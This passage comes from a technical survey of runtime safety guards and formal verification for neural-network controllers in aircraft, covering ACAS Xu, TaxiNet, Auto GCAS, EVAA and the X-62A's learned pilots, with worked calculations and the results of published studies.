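so they could rewrite the whole network as a set of differential equations, one stage per layer. They joined these to the equations for the vehicle's motion and gave the combined system to existing software that computes every state a system can reach. If none of those states is a crash, the vehicle is safe within the model. Ivanov and colleagues proved in this way that a network would steer a simulated quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. The ACAS Xu networks have the other kind of unit, and the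 system switches between 45 of them, so they need a different method.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove those networks safe under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million small groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, to find the states from which the networks' advice would lead there. To make this manageable, they rounded the position, speed and heading before passing them to the network. If a backward path reached a point more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, a complete encounter could end in a near collision.

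The search usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks without the rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range but can't get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In another, more worrying encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turns it back into that path.

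The researchers completed one proof, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only with the rounding left in. The proof took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. At speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original system.

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would find these failures. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same height, the number engineers had used to evaluate the original networks, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. In nearly all of them, the aircraft was flying very slowly and the intruder very fast. Even 150 million simulations produced no near collision in which the aircraft flew faster than about 450 feet per second, although the backward search found one at 882. The simulations spread encounters evenly over all speeds and angles, unlike real traffic, so these counts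 are not accident rates.

### A bound on the probability

A yes-or-no analysis of whether a collision can happen becomes less useful once the aircraft can behave unpredictably, because some series of movements will nearly always end in one. In 2021, Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz of *Reluplex*) and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of a collision with VerticalCAS, which advises the aircraft to climb or descend.

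The encounter model is fairly pessimistic. Each second, the intruder is equally likely to hold its vertical speed, accelerate upwards at an eighth of gravity or accelerate downwards at the same rate. The aircraft responds to each advisory a second late, and after an advisory to climb or descend it accelerates the wrong way 20 per cent of the time.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each one. For a cell c, the bound on the probability of a near collision is

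P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ Pᵢ,

where a ranges over those advisories, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th movement that could follow, and Pᵢ is the highest bound among the cells that movement could reach. The calculation assumes the worst advisory and the worst next cell every time, so the true probability can't be higher under the same model.

When the cells are large, these worst cases accumulate. In a simplified trial, the first bound was 1, which is true of any probability. Splitting the cells near a possible collision lowered it to about 0.03. For the full model, the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and below 0.0473 if both are flying level. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Katz and colleagues note that the method won't scale to inputs such as images.

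The six per cent bound applies to the worst starting state, after an encounter has begun. If every near collision counted as catastrophic, this bound would meet the airliner limit of one in a billion flight hours only if such encounters happened less than once in 60 million hours. Part of the risk comes from the original table of advice that the network imitates. The probabilities for that table were only slightly lower, so perfect imitation would not have reduced the risk much.

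### Catching the network's mistakes in advance

A safety net handles the states where the network's output differs from the original table's. Engineers find these states before flight and store the original table's outputs for them in a much smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the state isn't listed. This is simpler than Simplex switching because the guard doesn't have to predict where the aircraft is going.

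Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version from 2021, which divided part of the ACAS Xu state space into 304,000 boxes. A verifier checked whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Any box that failed, or that the verifier couldn't settle, went into the safety net, so the safety net also covered states where the network might have been right but the verifier couldn't prove it. That version assumed both aircraft flew at the same height and at constant speeds.

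Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS on a grid of points instead of boxes. They trained networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, using three kinds of unit, and repeated each training run five times. They then ran each network on every grid point and stored its mistakes. They used no separate test data. This would be a serious error in most machine learning, but these networks only had to memorise a finite list, and the training data included every input they would ever receive.

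Networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units each worked best. Smaller networks made more mistakes, which enlarged the safety net, while larger ones took up more space without reliably making fewer mistakes.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
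| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the memory of current flight computers. On a workstation, they produced an advisory in less than 50 microseconds, and the aircraft needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues report that HorizontalCAS is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than a table-based ACAS X, which would need 4 GiB or more.

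That comparison is too favorable to the networks, because the safety net returns only the best advisory at each grid point, not the scores behind it. A plain list with one byte per grid point would hold the same advice without a network. It would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the safety net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VerticalCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but using half a byte per point could shrink the list to about 17 MiB. Networks might save more space at full scale, where one part of the standard's horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states. The study didn't train networks for a system that large, and the researchers warn against estimating its size from the sizes they report.

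The guarantee of correct answers also applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point. The HorizontalCAS grid has a direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 15,000 feet, that is nearly 1,200 feet sideways, more than twice the radius of a near collision. The original system interpolates between neighbouring points instead of rounding, so its advice may differ. The 2021 boxes had no such gaps. Christensen and colleagues leave closing the gaps between grid points to future work.

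Even so, the method suits certification because the table is the kind of complete written requirement that DO-178C calls for and most learned controllers lack. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point meets several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one on how well a network handles inputs outside its training data, because every grid point is in the training data. A poor network would also pass this check, but it would need a larger table of corrections.

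### Why few other networks are this easy to guard

The method depends on having few inputs. HorizontalCAS passes each network three numbers, which the grid divides into 53,792 combinations. Even ALVINN's coarse camera image from 1989 had 960 pixels, and with 256 brightness levels per pixel there would be about 10²³¹² possible images, too many for any computer to run a network on all of them.

It also needs a trusted answer for every state. The ACAS Xu table existed before the networks did, so engineers could identify each mistake and already had the correct answer. A network that steers from a camera usually has no such table to replace, so its guard has to assess the vehicle's situation during the journey, as TaxiNet's guards do for an aircraft on the ground.

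The table can be used to check only the network's decision, not its inputs. The network and its safety net rely on the same measurements of the intruder aircraft, so a sensor error can still cause both to fail.

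## TaxiNet: a camera network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway or runway from a camera image. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, NASA and several universities have designed guards for this task, but they disagree about what a guard should monitor.

### From image to steering angle

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines a version of TaxiNet that has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The network outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to that line in degrees. On 11,108 test images, the network's average errors were about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

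A conventional controller then steers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the rule for a smaller relative, TinyTaxiNet, in an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The steering angle is

−0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the network's estimate of the distance and θ its estimate of the angle. The network doesn't command the wheel itself, but the controller has no other source of information, so a wrong estimate becomes a wrong turn.

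Some wrong estimates do little harm. If the network always reports the aircraft as one metre further right than it is, the controller steers left until the reported distance is zero, and the aircraft settles one metre left of the centreline. An error that changes with the aircraft's position or the light is more dangerous because the controller may keep steering the wrong way.

### Why nobody can write the full specification

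An ACAS Xu query needs only five ranges of numbers, but TaxiNet's input is 216,000 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Nobody can list every image a given position could produce, and setting a range for each pixel would mostly include images no camera could take.

One way around this is to train a second network to generate runway images for the taxiing network, using the aircraft's distance and angle plus two numbers that vary the picture's appearance. Joined together, the two networks have only four inputs, which a verifier can handle. Ladner and colleagues still included such a pair in their 2026 verification competition. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If it never generates the aircraft's own shadow, the proof doesn't apply when that shadow is in view.

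### The Collins design

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on a guard for Boeing's taxiing system, under a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The design follows the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes two goals for the guard: to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

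The guard has four monitors, three of which estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network.

| Monitor | What it does | When the guard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that GPS measures | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both of the others are unavailable |
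| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover after an intervention |

The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. If GPS velocity is off by 2 centimetres per second, the position is off by 1.2 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error that grows with the square of time and reaches 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor is therefore useful for a few seconds at most, starting from the best estimate from the other monitors. The vision monitor doesn't drift, so the guard also uses it to reset the GPS position.

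A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" compares that monitor's estimate with the safety limits, checking both where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. The manager then issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT.

Suppose the aircraft is travelling at 5 metres per second, points 10 degrees away from the centreline and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts about 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, it needs 3.1 metres and drifts about half a metre. SLOW therefore lets the aircraft go closer to the edge before it has to stop, and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. A simple Simplex switch, with no setting between full speed and a halt, would cause more aircraft to stop on runways.

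The selector is a weak point because it relies on each monitor's estimate of its own accuracy. If GPS is wrong by 6 metres but reports an uncertainty of 1 metre, the selector will keep using it even when the other monitors disagree. If the vision monitor uses the same camera as the network, both can also fail from a common cause that doesn't affect the GPS and inertial sensors.

Collins's engineers generated the code for the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code matches those specifications. The proof does not show that the specified limits are right.

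To test the guard, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The guard intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but Cofer reports no rates of missed or false interventions. Networks trained on images from the wrong time of day also make large errors, which are fairly easy to catch.

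Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. On a runway they probably can, because GPS can measure the aircraft's distance from a mapped line. This raises the question of why the aircraft needs the network at all. One answer is that the guard can be much less precise, because it only has to detect whether the aircraft is about to leave the pavement, while the network has to keep it near the line.

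### Shadows, and dirt on the lens

NASA researchers instead studied when the network fails, then wrote monitors for those conditions. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) ran a taxiing network in the X-Plane flight simulator and analysed it with SYSAI, a statistical tool.

Each simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes, so a computer can complete only roughly 480 a day. SYSAI fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trip, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.

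He and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and direction. When they required the aircraft to stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of the centreline, almost every trip failed. At 40 feet about half succeeded, and trips that started to the left of the line succeeded much more often than those that started to the right. At 50 feet every trip succeeded. The starts were deliberately awkward, so these results don't give failure rates for normal taxiing, but they show how much a success rate depends on the chosen limit.

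Time of day mattered even more. With a 40-foot limit, the system performed well only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. All the training images were taken at 9 a.m. Earlier in the morning the runway was darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow appeared in the picture. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) reports that the system then effectively stopped working.

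The monitoring software, R2U2, checks rules about how signals change over time. He and Schumann list 28 rules, some of which address EASA's assurance objectives on reducing risk. They include:

- The aircraft must be on the right runway and start near the expected position.
- The network's output must not freeze, or jump about wildly.
- The aircraft must not weave down the runway.
- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m.

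The last rule is easy to apply and would prevent many failures, but the time of day is a poor substitute for measuring the light. Shadows at 2 p.m. are longer in December than in June, and in the simulations the success rate had already begun to fall at 2 p.m.

Many of the rules allow brief violations to avoid false interventions. In one example from He and colleagues, the monitor raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off the line for over 10 seconds. At that angle and 5 metres per second, the top speed another of their rules allows, an aircraft can drift 8.7 metres in 10 seconds. This would be acceptable on a wide runway if the aircraft started on the centreline, but not on a taxiway with 8 metres on either side.

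That rule also relies on the network's own estimate of the angle. If the network's estimate steadily shows a crooked aircraft as straight, the output neither freezes nor jumps, so the alarm does not go off. NASA's monitor uses navigation data for the starting position and speed, but the Collins guard is stronger here because it measures the distance from the line independently throughout the trip.

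NASA researchers (He et al.) studied camera faults in more detail, placing a black square on the simulated image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions, but it was risky near the horizon and close to the front wheel, where the researchers suspect the network looks for the centreline.

A monitor that stopped the aircraft for any dirt would therefore intervene far too often. The paper's monitor uses a conventional program to find the blocked parts of the image, compares them with a map of the risky regions, and adds up a weighted risk score. If the score is too high, further rules check that the obstruction persists and isn't just darkness. The monitor can then switch to dead reckoning (estimating the position from speed and direction), or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

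The 2024 version can also switch to a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The first network failed when dirt covered certain places, so the guard switches to the second when dirt appears in one of them. A separate rule stops the guard from switching back and forth too often.

This keeps the aircraft moving but gives weaker protection than a Simplex recovery function, because the second network is also unproven and the case for using it depends on the same simulator. A proven fallback still has to be ready in case neither network is good enough.

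### With the check and without it

Păsăreanu and colleagues asked how much a guard improves the safety of the whole system. Their guard checks the network's internal activity rather than the aircraft's position or the camera. It looks for patterns that tend to accompany an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If it finds one, the system takes another image. The system aborts after a set number of rejections in a row.

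To avoid modelling every possible image, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They divided the distance into five bands and the angle into three. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses bands 3.2 metres wide for distance and about 23 degrees wide for angle in the same task. For each true band, they counted how often the network's estimate fell in each band. For example, 7,035 test images showed the aircraft pointing roughly straight ahead. The network put 4,748 of them in the right band, so in the model it has a 67.5 per cent chance of being right in that situation.

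They added a simple controller and rules for how the aircraft moves, then used a program called PRISM to calculate the chance that the aircraft reaches an error state. It is in an error state if it is more than 8 metres from the line or pointing more than 35 degrees away from it. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead.

| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 |
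| Distance in the right band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Angle in the right band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Aircraft pointing right but read as pointing left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Error state within five moves | 7.5% | 3.6% |

The last row is calculated by multiplying the published probabilities, excluding aborted runs. The check makes the network only slightly more accurate, but it roughly halves the risk because it removes many of the worst mistakes. When the aircraft points right and the network classifies it as pointing left, the controller may turn it further right. In this model, that single turn is enough to put the aircraft in an error state.

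Neither risk would be acceptable on a real taxiway, but the coarse model probably exaggerates both, so the comparison between the columns is more useful than the numbers themselves. One wrong turn moves the model aircraft by a whole band, whereas a real aircraft turns gradually and takes many more images as it does so. He and Schumann found that both of their networks steered satisfactorily despite errors in their estimates because the controller was robust.

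The check also missed about two thirds of the network's mistakes. Judged by angle band, the network got 3,333 images wrong, and the check rejected only 1,143 of them. It also rejected 840 images where the band was right, though the network's angle may still have been wrong by more than 5 degrees in some of these.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report a very small chance of aborting. The check rejects 17.9 per cent of images, so if rejections are independent, the chance of three in a row is about 0.6 per cent. Over 30 positions, the chance of aborting is then about 16 per cent, and allowing five attempts at each position would reduce that total to about 0.6 per cent. But successive images are unlikely to be independent, because a shadow that causes one rejection will still be there a tenth of a second later. The real system would probably abort more often in bad light and less often in good light.

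All these figures assume that the network will see the same mix of conditions in use as in the test images. That assumption did not hold in NASA's afternoon simulations. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of test images, but the intervals don't cover a change in conditions either, and calculating them took too long beyond four steps.

### Guards that allow for misreading

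In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tried to build the network's uncertainty into the guard's decisions. They had the network return a set of possible positions instead of one estimate, and used separate labelled images to make the set large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The guard permits a turn only if it would be safe from every position in the set.

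They tested the guard on a simulated wheeled robot following a taxiway line, with 5,500 images. It generally reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. But the sets of possible positions grew as the certainty target rose, and the guard more often had no action that was safe from every position in the set. With a 95 per cent certainty target, the robot completed more trips than with a guard that assumed perfect perception. With higher targets, it got stuck so often that it could complete fewer.

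Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the history of images and actions as well. Their guard also allows for the fact that engineers know the network's error rates only roughly. Suppose a right turn is safe only if the aircraft is left of the line, which the guard considers 40 to 60 per cent likely. The network now reports "left". It does so in 70 to 90 per cent of cases when the aircraft really is on the left, and in 20 to 40 per cent when it isn't. In the worst case, the probability that the aircraft is on the left is

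(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

A guard that requires 60 per cent would block the turn. If it used the middle of each range instead, it would calculate 73 per cent and allow the turn.

TaxiNet was one of four test problems in that study, and the method improved safety over earlier guards. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models. The guarantee also holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, so a new kind of shadow could invalidate it.

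*SAFE-TAXI* (2025) tested a related taxiing system, which includes run-time safety checks, on four real Night Vapor aircraft. That system coordinates several aircraft, and the tests were not tests of TaxiNet. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies a similar idea to landing, using a network that estimates the uncertainty of its own runway measurements. The developers tested it on a dataset of runway images.

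### How far the results carry over

A runway is an unusually easy place to use a guard. The scene varies little, the centreline's position is known, and the aircraft moves slowly enough to stop within a few metres. A lane-keeping car has a similar task, but its surroundings vary much more and stopping suddenly may cause a crash. Some monitors for these cars have to predict failures from the road image alone, without a reliable independent measurement of the car's position.

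Engineers can guard any camera network by monitoring the vehicle or by monitoring for known faults. NASA's obstruction monitor might miss a water droplet that bends the image without darkening it, because the researchers modelled dirt as a black square. Engineers could add a rule for droplets, but only after someone had thought of them. The Collins position monitors would react to drift from any cause, as long as they were accurate and left enough room to stop. A sensible guard would use both kinds of monitor, since a fault monitor can act before the aircraft begins to drift.

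Engineers can also deal with a known fault by retraining the network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how the VerifAI toolkit can search for failures of Boeing's system and help retrain the network. But the new network may have different weak spots, so engineers would have to redraw NASA's map of risky dirt positions after each update. The limits in the Collins position monitors could stay the same.

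The Collins team next turned to collision avoidance in flight, where HALT is not an option. Its later plans included decisions about whether to abandon a landing or take-off.

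## Learned autopilots in fighter aircraft and small drones

Since 2014, US Air Force fighters have carried a guard that takes over in flight. The controller it overrides is a human pilot.

### A guard built for human pilots

Hard turns can make a fighter pilot faint or lose track of which way is up. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

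In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe how such a system works. It measures the aircraft's motion and predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre. It also scans a map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a simple profile, then compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in both. If the path would pass too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

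Suppose a jet is diving at 250 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 125 metres of height in that second. If it then curves upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s², it follows a circle with a radius of 250²/40, or about 1,560 metres, and loses another

1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres.

The guard therefore has to act at least 335 metres above the ground, plus a margin for map and measurement errors. Over flat ground, the jet is then less than three seconds from impact.

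AFRL says the recovery starts "at the last instant". Acting so late should keep false interventions rare, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

Auto-GCAS saved an unconscious F-16 pilot in what *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) calls the fourth confirmed save. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. These cases are good evidence that the guard works, since an unconscious pilot would not have pulled up.

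The eleven successes are weaker evidence of how often Auto GCAS works. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. Eleven successes without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it misses fewer than about one case in four. The 98 per cent estimate must therefore depend on other evidence, such as simulations and studies of past crashes.

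More air forces now want Auto GCAS. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation after losing an F-16V at sea in January 2026. It also reports that both countries have been testing new flight software since July. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel will soon fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports similar plans for US Navy jets.

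Auto GCAS's calculation does not depend on why the aircraft is heading for the ground, so it could also guard an aircraft flown by a neural network, as long as the ground is the only danger.

### Several hazards at once

NASA extended the idea to other dangers in its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Hook and Skoog describe separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. The FAA's interest in the design led to the first edition of ASTM F3269, the standard for aircraft guards.

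Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one large one because engineers can verify each separately. But the monitors may then select different manoeuvres. For example, if a drone's engine fails near the edge of its permitted airspace and the only empty field lies outside, the boundary monitor would select a turn back, while the forced-landing monitor would select a landing in the field.

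EVAA resolves such conflicts with a component called the "moral compass". Each monitor requests a manoeuvre and reports the consequence of not performing it, and the moral compass selects the request with the gravest consequence. Written rules set the priorities, including when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. In the example, the moral compass should select landing in the field if turning back would bring the drone down on houses.

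This makes each monitor simpler, but the component that chooses between them becomes critical, because five correct monitors are little use if its rules rank their requests wrongly. EVAA also includes an integrity manager, which checks whether the measurements agree with one another and with the aircraft's expected motion. A second switch lets some protection continue after the integrity manager finds a fault.

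The monitors send manoeuvre requests to another component, which translates them for the existing autopilot that flies the aircraft. Engineers can therefore move the monitors to a new aircraft without rewriting them, though each monitor still needs data on what that aircraft can do. One test aircraft, the HQ-90 drone, weighs up to 115 pounds at take-off, far less than an F-16.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

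The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and test new flight software. In December 2022, a machine-learning system controlled its flight path in flights for Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme. The head of the Air Force Test Pilot School said this was a first for a fighter (DefenseScoop, 2024).

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a network, trained by reinforcement learning, that flew a simulated X-62A. The network set the throttle, roll rate and load factor (the number of g's the aircraft pulls). On the real aircraft, conventional software converts roll and load-factor commands into movements of the control surfaces, so a network at this level has to choose manoeuvres but does not have to stabilise the jet.

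The aircraft has its own safety system to protect it against experimental software. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, list quantities the system may monitor, including airspeed, load factor, roll rate and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If one exceeds its limit, the system disconnects the experiment and returns control to a human safety pilot. The limits are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16, so the pilot has room to recover.

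The test team introduced dogfighting gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, then nose-to-nose engagements (Washington Times, 2024). In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human pilot in another F-16. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which left the safety pilots little time to react.

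Officials did not disclose who won. An earlier learned pilot had beaten a human five times out of five in a simulator, but it had not been trained in the rules that keep pilots safe. According to Defense One (2024), the real flights were meant to show that such systems can be tested safely.

Two pilots were aboard with a switch to turn the network off, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over. This is encouraging, but there were only 21 flights. Even if all 21 had used the same software, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that pilots would have to take over on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights.

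Engineers retrained the network daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, and Edwards Air Force Base reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The record is therefore better evidence for the test method, which included limits and safety pilots, than for any one version of the network.

In May 2024, the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). A year later, a military test pilot pointed out in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the aircraft had not yet combined learned control with real-world sensors or flown against uncooperative opponents.

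The Air Force has since begun to use real sensors. In April 2026, learned software used live infrared data to direct the X-62A towards another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reports 27 practice intercepts in eight flights.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned autopilot was flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA has several of these aircraft and plans to test multiple learned autopilots on them.

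### A filter for the flight limits

A dogfight often takes an aircraft close to its limits, so a guard that forces it into a fixed escape manoeuvre would interrupt many useful moves. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that instead blends the pilot's command with a backup command. The team tested it on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a network.

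At each step, Guardrails simulates the backup manoeuvre and finds the smallest safety margin h along the simulated path. The command it sends is

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

and β is a positive number that the engineers choose. Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude and β is 0.01 per metre. With a margin of 300 metres, the backup has a weight of 5 per cent. At 70 metres it has about half, and at zero it has full control.

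Unlike most barrier filters, this one doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem or calculate how h changes with every part of the aircraft's state. That makes it practical for a complicated aircraft, but the blended command may differ more from the pilot's than safety requires.

Guardrails passed all 14 tests over five flights. In one test, it kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to break through both limits. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, trying to exceed a limit of 4 g.

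The load-factor test also showed a small difference between the mathematical proof and actual flight. In the model, the aircraft never overshoots its commanded load factor, so limiting the command enforces the limit. The real jet exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The overshoot did no harm at 4 g, but engineers would need to leave a margin below any limit that the airframe must not exceed.

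The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, so the tests are good evidence that the filter can restrain a hostile controller. They are weaker evidence that it can restrain a network, which might give rapidly changing commands that no human would. In the 2024 simulation, a barrier filter around a network kept a model of the X-62A within its collision and airspace limits. In April 2026 the Air Force also tested safety rules that hold an autonomous aircraft within set limits, but Kohler gives no results for them.

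### Finding the hazards before the flight

Hobbs and colleagues at AFRL and several other organisations analysed a hypothetical test called Have Leash. In this test, a network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted leader. One filter prevents collisions between them, and another keeps the wingman inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around its permitted airspace.

The team started from six hazards and used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous commands and misunderstandings as well as broken parts. For each signal in the system, analysts ask what happens if it is wrong, missing, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time.

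| Hazard | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Wingman comes too close to another aircraft or the ground | Collision filter, altitude limits and safety pilot |
| Wingman loses control | The test aircraft's own safety system and safety pilot |
| Wingman leaves the permitted airspace | Geofence filter and safety pilot |
| A manoeuvre harms the pilot or the airframe | The test aircraft's own safety system |
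| Test data is lost | Checks on the recorder |
| The planned test doesn't happen | Margins that prevent needless interruptions |

The collision filter's basic rule is that the distance between the aircraft must not fall below a set minimum. The wingman must also stay in a recoverable state, meaning that it can still stop closing before the distance falls below that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 50 metres, the aircraft are 100 metres apart and the wingman can reduce its closing speed by 3 m/s². It has 50 metres in which to stop closing, so it can recover only if its closing speed is at most √(2 × 3 × 50), or about 17 m/s.

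The analysis found several ways for the network to give an unsafe command. Its training might not have penalised dangerous manoeuvres, or its clock might drift out of step with the aircraft's. If the network sends nothing, the filter should work out a response from the last command.

The filters can also cause trouble:

- An operator might enter the wrong geofence.
- The filter might send a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots. The aircraft would then try to fly at 500 knots, or 844 feet per second, instead of 500 feet per second.
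- Someone might switch a filter off and back on when the wingman is already too close to the leader.
- The calculation might take too long, or there might be no safe command left to find.

Some of the fixes are simple. For example, the cockpit interface should check that the wingman is far enough from both the leader and the geofence before the filters start. Other fixes require coordinating the layers of protection. If a filter commands a turn that exceeds the aircraft's limits, the safety system will disconnect both the network and the filter in the middle of the escape, so the filter has to stay within those limits with some margin.

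A wrong position report is harder to deal with because the network and the filters use the same reports. If the reports place the leader 30 metres further away than it is, the network may steer towards a collision and the filters may not stop it. The aircraft's own safety system might not detect the danger either, since the aircraft's speed and angle of attack could be normal. The safety pilot is the most independent guard in the design because he or she can look out of the window.

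Some rules exist mainly to help the pilot. When the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, for example, the wingman should stay no higher than the leader so that the pilot can see it. The filters don't enforce these rules, and the engineers planned instead to penalize the network in training for breaking them. The filters also don't account for the leader's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it, so the pilot has to watch for that.

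This is a sensible design for a test, but an unmanned wingman in service would have no pilot aboard, so its makers would need other ways to detect wrong position reports and jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues also say designers should set acceptable rates of missed and false interventions, but propose no figures.

### Filtering commands under military rules

US military aircraft have to meet the airworthiness criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), by engineers from the same project, examines whether a filtered network could satisfy those criteria. The handbook assumes engineers can verify a controller directly, which is rarely practical for a complex network.

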